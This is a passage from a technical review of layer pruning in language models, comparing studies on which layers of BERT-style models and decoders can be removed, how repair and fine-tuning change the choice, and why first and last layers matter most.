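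Interactions also explain why deleting one continuous block without repair is usually a poor choice. A block of four groups contains three pairs of immediate neighbours, while four groups with gaps between them contain none. In all four models, whenever Su and colleagues removed four or more groups, the best set consisted of two or three separate runs, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) likewise reports that methods favouring continuous blocks often raise perplexity much more when they remove many layers. But with 7 layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, its own method and the one from *ShortGPT* had almost the same average accuracy on nine benchmarks, 57.2% and 57.1%.

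### How repair changes the best choice

Repairing the model with a linear map nearly reverses the advice about blocks. *ReplaceMe* fits a single map to the combined effect of each run of deleted layers, including their interactions. If A and B are neighbours and the map can supply one copy of the plural feature, most of the extra damage from losing both disappears.

Separate runs of removed layers don't get this benefit, because each run has its own map, fitted as if the rest of the model were intact. The second map therefore receives an input that the first cut has already changed. With repair, the best set Su and colleagues found was either one continuous block or a block and one other run. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexities for the largest number of layers they removed from each model in these tests.

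| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Block chosen by cosine, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

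In Qwen3-14B, the set of removed layers that did best without repair did worse with it. The set was made up of separate runs of layers, and the repair maps apparently interfered with each other more than they helped. The cosine column shows the block that *ReplaceMe* would choose, whose input and output point in the most similar directions. A continuous block can still be a poor choice, as in Gemma-3-4B, where this one gave nearly three times the perplexity of the best repaired set.

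This seems to contradict *ReplaceMe*, which reports that its cosine criterion finds the best or nearly the best block of eight layers to remove from Llama 3 8B. The results differ mostly because they use different measures. When Su and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B, the block selected by cosine was among the most accurate choices on five reasoning tasks, but removing it gave 79% higher perplexity than removing the set they had chosen with repair in mind.

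Whether a layer counts as removable sometimes depends on whether the remaining layers are repaired. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent tried to shorten a small language model without lowering its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, by more than 0.01. Deleting layer 5 met this limit after the agent adjusted about 130,000 weights in layer 4. Without that repair, the drop exceeded the limit by 0.0005. Deleting any second layer clearly exceeded the limit, and in all three runs the agent concluded that layers 0 and 1 had to stay.

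Fine-tuning can almost entirely hide the differences between layers. Hinostroza and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. After they removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned, the average score was 60.5 when they chose layers by accuracy and 59.6 when they chose by cosine, and even a random choice was competitive. The choice mattered again when they removed half the layers, with averages of 42.2 by accuracy, 31.2 by cosine and 20.5 at random. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because they used the test questions to pick the best of up to ten passes through the training data.

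A small performance drop after repair is weak evidence that a layer's features were specific. It shows that a linear map or some extra training can replace what the later layers need, which can also be true of a feature that every task uses. The drop without repair is closer to what premise 3 describes because it measures how much the trained model depends on the layer as it stands, although it also includes the damage from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

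## Which layers of language models can be removed

Early experiments that removed layers from BERT and similar models largely supported the prediction that lower layers matter more than upper ones. Decoders fit the prediction less well. They usually need their last layer, and which other layers can be removed depends on the task.

### BERT and similar models

Sajjad and colleagues tested their prediction on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have 12 layers each, and on DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT. They removed two, four or six layers from the larger models, then fine-tuned the remaining layers on each task for three epochs (passes through the training data). The seven tasks, which included judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They compared five ways of choosing which layers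 to remove: the top layers, the bottom layers, the middle layers, every second layer near the top, or the layers whose output was most similar to their input.

Removing the top layers reduced performance the least when four or six layers were removed, and removing the bottom layers reduced it the most in every model. Removing the top six layers lowered the average score over the seven tasks by 2.9 points for BERT, 1.8 for XLNet and 1.6 for RoBERTa. The paper's main result is that models can keep up to 98% of their performance after losing 40% of their parameters, which corresponds to half of the layers because the embedding matrix stays.

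These results fit the generality argument, but removing bottom layers also gives the remaining layers input unlike what they were trained on, while removing top layers does not. Some of the extra harm from removing bottom layers could therefore come from this mismatch rather than the loss of general features. Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned for longer to give the layers more time to adapt, but saw no benefit beyond three epochs.

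Removing fewer layers gave less consistent results. Removing layers 9 and 11 did less harm than removing layers 11 and 12, which suggests that the last layer was worth keeping even for a new task. Removing layers 6 and 7 from BERT lowered its score by about 1 point, compared with 1.3 points for the top two layers, but removing the same layers from XLNet severely damaged it. Choosing layers by similarity worked well for XLNet, where it meant removing layers 9 to 11, but poorly for BERT, where it meant removing layers 3 and 5.

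The number of layers that could be removed also depended on the task. On the duplicate-question task, XLNet stayed within one point of its full score with only its bottom three layers. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT could lose only one layer and stay within one point. Sajjad and colleagues describe QNLI and another inference task as more general tasks that need most of the network. If they are right, the upper layers also compute generally useful features, which counts against premise 2.

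*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) suggests that decoders may also work without their later layers, including the last, when people use them to represent text instead of generating it.

### Decoders and multiple-choice tests

Men and colleagues tested decoders that still had to predict the next token. They deleted layers one at a time from Llama-2-7B and from Baichuan2-7B, a mainly Chinese model, without retraining. The layers that made little difference were mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, while the first few layers and the last one were often critical. The importance of the last layer is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing a layer does steadily less damage the deeper it is.

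They then removed several layers at once, choosing those with the lowest block influence. Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its average score on 13 benchmarks without nine of its 32 layers, and Llama-2-13B kept 92% without ten of its 40. But on one of these benchmarks, the summarisation test XSum, the smaller model's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes text, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires it to rank a few options. Some multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Removing nine layers from a version of Llama-2-7B with low-precision weights left MMLU accuracy at about 43%, while perplexity rose from 8 to 41.

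Gromov and colleagues made larger cuts in seven decoders with 32 to 80 layers, from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. They deleted the block with the smallest angular distance, then fine-tuned the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to repair it. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which keeps the model's weights at low precision and trains only small added matrices.

MMLU accuracy stayed close to its original level as layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came when about 45 to 55% of the layers had been removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Fine-tuning delayed the drop only slightly, but it helped next-token prediction much more. After fine-tuning, the next-token loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

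Most of the deleted blocks were deep, because neighbouring deep layers had the most similar activations. Unusually, the Qwen models also had similar blocks among their shallow layers. Blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest angular distances, so Gromov and colleagues advise against ever removing it. They also tried simply removing the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy soon fell close to guessing, but when they repaired the model with further training, this method did about as well as choosing layers by similarity.

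#### Knowledge in shallow layers, reasoning in deep ones

Pruning hurt some abilities much more than MMLU accuracy. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deep layers are important for reasoning, or whether they matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test the second explanation, they had the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat over a wide range of pruning, so they favoured the first. On their reading, shallow layers probably store knowledge, and deep layers carry out more complex computations such as mathematical reasoning.

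They call this initial evidence. The written-reasoning test was not a strong one because the intact model scored only about 43% in that format, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

Gromov and colleagues divide layers by the kind of ability they support, whereas the generality argument ranks layers by how many tasks use their features. The two approaches can conflict. A single fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, helps with very few inputs, while arithmetic and step-by-step inference are useful in accounting, physics and programming. If the shallow layers hold the facts and the deep layers do the reasoning, then some of the most widely useful computations happen in the deep layers. Removing those layers would look harmless only because the main benchmark tests knowledge.

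The experiment shows that models can answer MMLU questions without many of their deep layers, but it doesn't show that the shallow layers store the knowledge. The knowledge could equally be in the middle layers, since Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when Su and colleagues cut middle layers from it.

### Deleting, swapping and reordering layers

Deleting single layers without repairing the model afterward shows more precisely which layers are sensitive. Lad and colleagues did this for each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately tested swapping each layer with the next. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of text and compared the predictions with those of the intact models.

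Models with one layer deleted or two neighbouring layers swapped kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, though this range evidently excludes the worst cases. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and the model then spread its probability over many tokens instead of favouring a few. The same changes did little harm in the middle layers. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust to both changes.

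Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of the Pythia models but largely preserved those of GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found that the first layer was crucial but that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. This agrees with what Lad and colleagues found for the first layer but conflicts with what Men and colleagues found for the last.

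If a model keeps 95% of its top predictions after pruning, a 100-token answer will contain about five changes. Many of them would be harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but one wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed how models ran blocks of consecutive middle layers, keeping the first and last few layers in place. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B and BERT-Large, and did no fine-tuning in the Llama experiments. They tested Llama-2-7B on science questions, commonsense problems, maths problems and word prediction. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

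| Change | How the altered model runs its middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All of them run on the same input, the model averages their outputs, and it does this three times |
| Random order | Each runs once, in a shuffled sequence |
| Reverse order | Each runs once, from the last to the first |
| Parallel | All of them run once on the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
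| Skipping | None of them runs |
| Repetition | The central layer runs in place of every one of them |

Running the middle layers in reverse order did less harm than removing them, even though it gives nearly all of them unfamiliar input. The harm from removal must therefore come partly from losing what the layers compute, not only from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

Because repeating one layer many times failed, Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a common representation but perform different functions. The experiment is less decisive than it seems, because they also found that this repetition pushes the residual stream outside its usual range. Garcia found that replacing a single middle layer with its neighbour in GPT-2 Medium can do much less damage.

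Layer order mattered most for mathematics. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell steeply. In one example, the altered model set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

Skipping a given share of the middle layers had a similar effect in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. Mistral 7B also behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially when its layers were reordered. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on a science test after skipping layers improved its performance when fewer than 30% of the layers were missing and worsened it when more were. The fine-tuning lasted one epoch on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about the effect of longer training on general text.

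### Tasks that require a written answer

The impression that most layers are dispensable comes partly from how researchers score the models. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each altered model on MMLU in three ways. Two of the methods used only the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and with these, only the earliest layers mattered much. In the third, the model wrote text until it reached an answer, and deleting middle or deep layers also caused substantial drops in score.

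The sensitive layers also varied with the task. The table shows the results of deleting single layers from Llama-3.1-8B. In the retrieval task, the model finds the value that goes with a given key. MathQA is a multiple-choice maths test.

| Test | How the model answers | Largest drop in accuracy (points) | Sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value retrieval | Ranks options | About 80 | The first few |
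| HellaSwag | Ranks options | About 30 | Early |
| MathQA | Ranks options | About 6 | Early, with some loss in the middle |
| GSM8K | Writes out its reasoning | 60 or more | Early and middle |

Gromov and colleagues treated HellaSwag as a reasoning test because scores on it fell as soon as they pruned Llama-2-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, deleting a middle or late layer barely changed the score and sometimes improved it slightly. Both findings can be correct, since the experiments used different models and removed different numbers of layers. But HellaSwag is weak evidence that reasoning depends on deep layers.

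Results on GSM8K give firmer evidence that later layers matter, but some earlier layers matter too. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last, counting from 0) from Qwen3-8B sharply reduced accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on middle and deep layers. But layer 6 is fairly early in a 36-layer model, and their results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that its early and middle layers are important for reasoning. Neither model divides neatly into shallow layers for knowledge and deep layers for reasoning.

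Song and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation. It scored higher on GSM8K than the original and was slightly more robust to losing deep layers, but deleting early or middle layers still did serious damage.

#### Single deletions in mathematics and programming

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that removing a single layer had large effects in three other models. They removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested each on GSM8K, the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and XSum. They generally excluded the first layer from the analysis because removing it gave such poor results.

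Some early layers of Qwen and some deeper layers of Llama could each be removed with hardly any effect. Removing certain other layers, at depths that differed between models, sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming. Summarisation survived most single deletions, but it collapsed when Men and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama-2-7B.

Accumulated errors can't fully explain these drops. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 200 short questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and looked only at the first token of each answer. Deleting layers near the middle still substantially lowered accuracy. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen led it to write programs with many more unbalanced parentheses.

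Repetitive or rambling text is not enough to explain the drops either. Qwen and Llama still wrote fluently when altered near the layers that mattered most for mathematics and programming. Mistral without layer 24 gave valid answers and then rambled, but its task scores did not fall.

Whether such layers count as general depends on which tasks the researcher includes. Most classification tests do not require arithmetic, so a researcher who used only those tests would rate the layers as specific. But many kinds of practical problem do require it, and removing these layers severely impaired the model's arithmetic.

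Repairing the pruned models restored less of this ability than of others. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy on the short arithmetic questions from 72.5% to 29% across three models, and fine-tuning on answers written by the intact models raised it only to 51.1%. Shrestha and colleagues also tried to make recovery easier by retraining all of the pruned models' weights on GSM8K's own training questions. The pruned Llama's accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the intact model's 79.3%. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

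More training may not fully restore a model after layers are removed. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the remainder on about 94 billion tokens, several hundred times as many as Gromov and colleagues used. The model still had a large deficit in simple arithmetic. Its developers report stronger results after additional training in mathematics, code and following instructions, so the loss may not be permanent.

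*Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports a similar split in Nemotron-H 8B, a hybrid model in which each layer is a single attention, MLP or Mamba (recurrent) component. After 4 to 26 layers were removed and the model was trained on 126 billion tokens, scores on core knowledge tests were largely unchanged, but mathematics and coding scores had fallen significantly. Knowledge scores therefore seem to recover more easily than mathematics and coding scores, even in a model that is not a pure transformer.

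### Attention and MLP sublayers

A layer may be hard to remove because of only one of its two sublayers, attention or the MLP. Men and colleagues removed each sublayer separately from the last layer of Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity using 100 samples from a collection of books. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 7.65 without the attention sublayer, to 12.35 without the MLP, and to 13.37 without the whole layer.

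Larger cuts show the same contrast between attention and MLP sublayers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of Mistral. Siddiqui and colleagues found that its MMLU accuracy stayed above 60% without 12 attention sublayers but fell below 30% without four MLP sublayers. The study by He and colleagues measured average accuracy over several tasks, which fell from 70.3% to 69.7% without eight attention sublayers and to 53.4% without eight MLP sublayers. For a Llama model, the average was 68.2% intact, 68.1% without the attention sublayers and 61.9% without the MLP sublayers.

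According to *GatePrune* (2025), an attention sublayer typically has about half as many parameters as an MLP sublayer. By that estimate, the 12 attention sublayers that could be removed from Mistral had more parameters in total than the four MLP sublayers that could not, so size does not explain the difference. On long texts, removing attention sublayers can save more time than removing MLP sublayers. In an example from the same paper, attention takes twice as long to run as the MLP at about 3,000 tokens.

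Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention sublayers from each of five models, starting with those whose input and output were most similar. Most of the removed sublayers were in later layers. Removing eight of Llama-2-7B's 32 attention sublayers lowered its score from 76.3% to 74.2% on a set of easy science questions and from 77.7% to 76.5% on yes-or-no questions.

Even where accuracy held up, calibration often got worse, meaning that the probabilities a model gave its answers were a poorer match for how often those answers were right. Standard explanation methods also often became worse at identifying the input words that drove a prediction. Removing a sublayer may therefore affect how far users can rely on a model even if its accuracy doesn't drop.

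Some individual attention heads are essential for particular tasks. Song and colleagues found that disabling certain single heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while disabling most of the others made little or no difference. In Llama-2-7B, removing the last layer's entire attention sublayer hardly changed perplexity. Because both the model and the measure differ, these results don't show which one explains the contrast.

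Early layers are usually essential, but the attention in them is not always. In Nemotron-H, the first attention component was among the least important parts of the network. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled individual heads and found little effect in the early layers of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, though disabling early heads in Llama-3.1-8B occasionally reduced accuracy. When one head is removed, others that do the same work could make up for it, so these results don't mean that a model could lose all of its early attention.

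For models that reason at length, it may be better to keep every layer and make the MLPs narrower. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) compared ways of pruning Qwen3-14B, using the model's own written solutions to competition maths problems. At every size of cut, narrowing only the MLPs changed the final activations less than removing sublayers or narrowing the attention did. The comparison did not measure how many problems the pruned models solved.

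### Results by position in the network

The studies agree most about the first layer. In the table, "early" means roughly the first quarter of the network after the first layer, and "late" means roughly the last third before the final layer.

| Position | Main finding | Exceptions and disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Deleting it ruins a decoder's predictions | None of the single-deletion studies reports a decoder that works well without it |
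| Early layers | Removing them often does serious harm, and cuts from the bottom were the worst choice in BERT and similar models | Shrestha and colleagues found some early layers of Qwen-2.5 that made almost no difference |
| Middle layers | Losing or swapping one usually has little effect on next-token prediction or multiple-choice accuracy | Arithmetic and GSM8K can suffer badly, and XLNet tolerated the loss of two middle layers poorly |
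| Late layers | Many decoders can lose several with little effect on MMLU, especially after repair | Mathematics and programming can drop sharply, at depths that vary by model |
| Last layer | Most decoder studies find it important for generating text | The 2023 tuned-lens study found little effect on perplexity, and models adapted to other tasks may not need it |

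## Other explanations of why some layers can be removed

A layer's depth could affect how much removing it harms the model's performance, regardless of how many tasks use its features. Deleting an early layer can disturb more later layers. The first and last layers connect the rest of the model to the vocabulary. In pre-norm models, the residual stream also grows in magnitude with depth, so a late layer's output is a smaller part of the total.

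### How far the effects of a deletion spread

Gromov and colleagues expect removing shallow layers to harm the model's performance more than removing deep ones, because a deletion disturbs every layer after it. In a 32-layer model, deleting layer 2 disturbs 30 later layers, while deleting layer 31 disturbs one.

A layer is also safer to remove if it barely changes the residual stream, because the next layer still receives almost its usual input. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the stream changes slowly after some number of initial layers, which would be a second reason why later layers are safer to remove.

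In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the output of each later layer changed, relative to its normal size. They used ten maths problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later outputs substantially, and much more than skipping one in the second half did.

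This supports the first step of the argument, but not the conclusion that late layers matter less. Layers in the second half were about as important as earlier ones for the model's prediction at the current token. Their outputs go directly into the final sum, so they can affect the prediction even if no later layer responds to them.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on predictions for later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect, apart from a few at the very top. They infer that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the current token. The experiment used few prompts and recorded the largest change over all positions, so it shows how much a deletion can change predictions better than how much it usually does.

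#### Whether errors grow

The number of later layers increases the damage only if those layers pass the error on or enlarge it. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, measured this in six models. They added a small disturbance to the embeddings and compared the disturbed stream $\hat h_\ell$ with the normal stream $h_\ell$ at each layer:

$$V_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}, \qquad \rho_\ell = \frac{V_{\ell+1}}{V_\ell}.$$

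$V$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the stream. A layer shrinks the relative error if $\rho$ is below 1 and enlarges it if $\rho$ is above 1. For example, if an error starts at 10% of the stream's length, $V$ is 0.01. After 20 layers, the error falls to 6% if $\rho$ is 0.95 at every layer, or rises to 16% if $\rho$ is 1.05.

| Model | Steps between layers that shrank the error | Largest $\rho$ |
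|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 |
| LFM2-2.6B (hybrid) | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

The relative error shrank at more than half of the steps in every model. The error usually keeps growing in absolute terms, and the layers do not correct it, but the residual stream can grow faster. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer makes the stream about 11 times as long and the error about 5.5 times as long, so the relative error halves.

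These measurements weaken the simple version of the argument, in which each additional layer makes the damage worse. Damage could still cascade after a deletion, because removing a whole layer can disturb the stream far more than the small errors in this test. The measurements are also noisy, and the largest $\rho$ ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 between repeated runs.

GPT-2 Small gives stronger evidence that something else makes early layers important. All its layers shrink relative errors, so an error of a given relative size should do less harm if it starts earlier. Yet when Basu and colleagues heavily compressed one layer at a time, compressing the first raised perplexity from 23 to about 1.5 million, while compressing any of the seventh to eleventh raised it only to between 26 and 29. The spread of errors alone cannot explain this difference in this model. The same compression must have damaged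 the first layer more, or the model must depend more on that layer's output.

They also removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, choosing them in two ways. Counting from 0, the first set was layers 7, 9 to 14 and 30, and the second was layers 21 and 23 to 29. Under the cascade argument, removing the first set should do more damage because most of its layers are earlier. But the model's perplexity was lower without the first set (16.2) than without the second (25.3). Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was slightly higher without the second set, at 59.9% against 58.3%.

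In Mistral-7B, the most removable layers were deep ones, layers 23 to 27. The first set for Llama contained the layers with $\rho$ closest to 1. Removing such layers tended to do less harm in that model (the correlation between harm from removal and distance from 1 was 0.46). In Mistral-7B the correlation was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. How a layer affects small errors is therefore an unreliable guide to how much removing it harms the model.

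### Whether later layers compensate

Later layers might also compensate for a missing one, an effect called self-repair. An early layer has more layers after it that could compensate for its removal, so self-repair would counteract the cascade.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether later layers compensate for a disrupted one in a 7-billion-parameter decoder completing factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one attention sublayer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how strongly each later sublayer supported the model's original answer. In one example, when they did this to attention sublayer 18, sublayer 20 increased its support. Most other attention sublayers hardly changed. Several later MLPs, which normally reduced the answer's score, reduced it less.

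The researchers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the response did not come from training with parts missing. The response was also only partial, since the answer's score still fell on average. McGrath and colleagues note that the later sublayer might restore only this score, or might also restore the features that other layers would have used. A deletion would leave the rest of the model undisturbed only if those features were restored too.

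Normalisation can produce part of the effect without any later layer changing its output. Suppose the final stream is (6, 8) and the first number supports the right answer. The stream's length is 10, and normalisation divides by the length, so the first number becomes 0.6. If an attention head contributed (2, 4), removing it leaves (4, 4), which has a length of about 5.7, and the first number becomes 0.71 after normalisation. The normalised number rises even though the head supported the answer, because removing the head reduces the length by a larger proportion than the first number. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed such increases in trained models. They estimate that rescaling by the final normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

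Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like compensation after an ablation is usually opposition that existed before it. Suppose an early neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later one responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. If the early neuron is removed, the later one no longer subtracts anything, and the total falls to 0. The loss is 2, which is less than the 3 the early neuron contributed. The later neuron seems to have repaired part of the damage, but it follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

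To test this, they gave four models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They then turned this signal down in steps instead of removing it. If later components switched on only after a failure, their response would stay flat and then jump. Their response was instead close to a straight line over the signal's normal range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by passing it on. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at strengths between them.

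In this experiment, rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This figure is compatible with the 30% estimate because the two studies measured shares of different quantities in different components.

All of this evidence concerns attention sublayers, heads and neurons. Deleting a whole layer removes many signals at once, including ones that later layers were not opposing. Self-repair may reduce the damage from removing some middle layers, but it cannot explain how the damage varies with depth, because the first layer has the most later layers to compensate for it and yet removing it does the most damage.

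A related explanation is that a residual network behaves like a collection of shorter networks. Information can go through each layer or around it, so three layers give eight paths, and deleting one layer leaves four. Lad and colleagues suggest that training spreads a prediction over many paths, which makes the model less dependent on any one of them. They also suggest that dropout during training and fewer parameters per layer helped GPT-2 tolerate deletions better than Pythia did.

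Deleting a layer at any depth removes half of the paths, so counting paths explains why models generally tolerate layer removal better than it explains why some layers matter more than others. It may also help explain why deeper models can lose more layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model did similar work in smaller steps, which would make each step easier to lose.

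### The first and last layers

Only the first layer reads the bare embeddings, so no later layer can do its job in the same way. Lad and colleagues describe it as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, the attention and MLP sublayers of each layer run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding and can act as a second, more elaborate lookup table.

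This description fits GPT-2 Small, where the first layer makes the residual stream vector about 11 times as long, so most of the second layer's input normally comes from the first layer. If the first layer is removed, normalisation rescales the bare embedding to the usual length but can't supply the missing content. Every later layer then receives input unlike anything in training.

The next few layers join word pieces into words and names, a process called detokenisation. Lad and colleagues compared inputs whose last word was split into four tokens with other inputs. When the last word was split this way, an attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B carried information from the word's earlier tokens to its last one, attending most strongly to the first. The head did not show this pattern on the other inputs.

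Detokenisation overlaps with the generality argument, since nearly every text contains words of several tokens. The first layer's role as an extension of the embedding does not depend on how many tasks use its features, because later layers need its output in a particular form even for a single task. The collapse that Lad and colleagues saw after swapping the first two layers somewhat supports the embedding explanation, because both layers still ran. But the first layer may have failed to compute its usual features from unfamiliar input, so the swap does not fully separate the effect of its output's form from that of its content.

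#### Large activations in early layers

Some early layers produce a few activations far larger than the rest. If later layers rely on these values, removing the layer that creates them could be especially harmful, but the evidence for this is thin. Basu and colleagues found that the most fragile early layers of GPT-2 Small had such extreme values. Their outputs also varied along fewer independent directions than those of later layers, and fewer of their MLP neurons were inactive. Because the three properties occurred together, the experiment does not show whether the large activations themselves make removal more harmful.

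The most sensitive part of the first layer is the matrix that expands the vector in its MLP. Compressing only this matrix raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000. The researchers attribute this to the matrix using nearly all of its available directions, which leaves little to discard safely. Larger models tolerated much more compression of the first layer, and in Mistral-7B no single layer was critical even with 90% of its weights removed. This does not mean that Mistral-7B could lose the whole first layer, because compressing a layer leaves part of its computation in place.

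#### The large change at the end

The last layer must leave the residual stream in a form that the unembedding matrix can turn into the right probabilities. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs were largest in the final layers of all 11 models they examined. These layers also had the most "suppression" neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence. Removing a layer that makes such a large correction would substantially harm the model's predictions, even if the layer's output served only next-token prediction.

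Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream. In models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families, the final layer generally changed it much more than the middle layers did. This was also true of a Llama model trained to make predictions from its intermediate layers, so having to produce a prediction is not enough to explain the large change at the final layer.

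The turn at the final layer develops during training. In Pythia-12B, the total increase in the change in direction at that layer rose from 1.1 a fifth of the way through training to 10.0 at the end, on a scale where the largest possible change is 100.

Shibata and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on changes in the stream's direction, weighted most heavily towards the last layers. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model with 30 layers, the final layer's average change dropped from the equivalent of about 32 degrees to 5. Most middle layers turned the stream slightly more than before. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 60.2% to 60.8%, so a model does not need a large final turn to perform well. They interpret the result as a better division of work between layers. A deletion test on the penalised model would show whether removing the last layer also does less damage, or whether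 its small remaining change is still essential.

### Growth of the residual stream

Pre-norm models do not rescale the residual stream between layers, so its magnitude usually grows as each layer adds its output. If the outputs of later layers do not grow as fast as the stream, they change its direction less and less.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the embedding and every layer's output have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, a stream with $\ell$ of these contributions has length $\sqrt{\ell}$. The next contribution turns it by

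$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\right).$$

| Contributions already in the stream | Length of the stream | Turn caused by the next one | Its block influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.293 |
| 25 | 5 | 11.3° | 0.019 |
| 64 | 8 | 7.1° | 0.008 |

The last layer in the table scores 38 times lower than the first, although both write equally long vectors. A pruning method based on similarity would therefore remove the last layer first, whatever it encodes. But if the final stream is the sum of 65 contributions, removing any one of them rotates it by the same 7.1 degrees. The score falls with depth because it compares each contribution with the stream at that layer rather than with the final stream.

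This comparison leaves out how later layers respond. Deleting the layer in the first row turns the next layer's input by 45 degrees, while deleting the one in the last row turns it by only 7.1 degrees. Growth of the stream can therefore make early deletions more damaging, and it can also make late layers look less important than they are.

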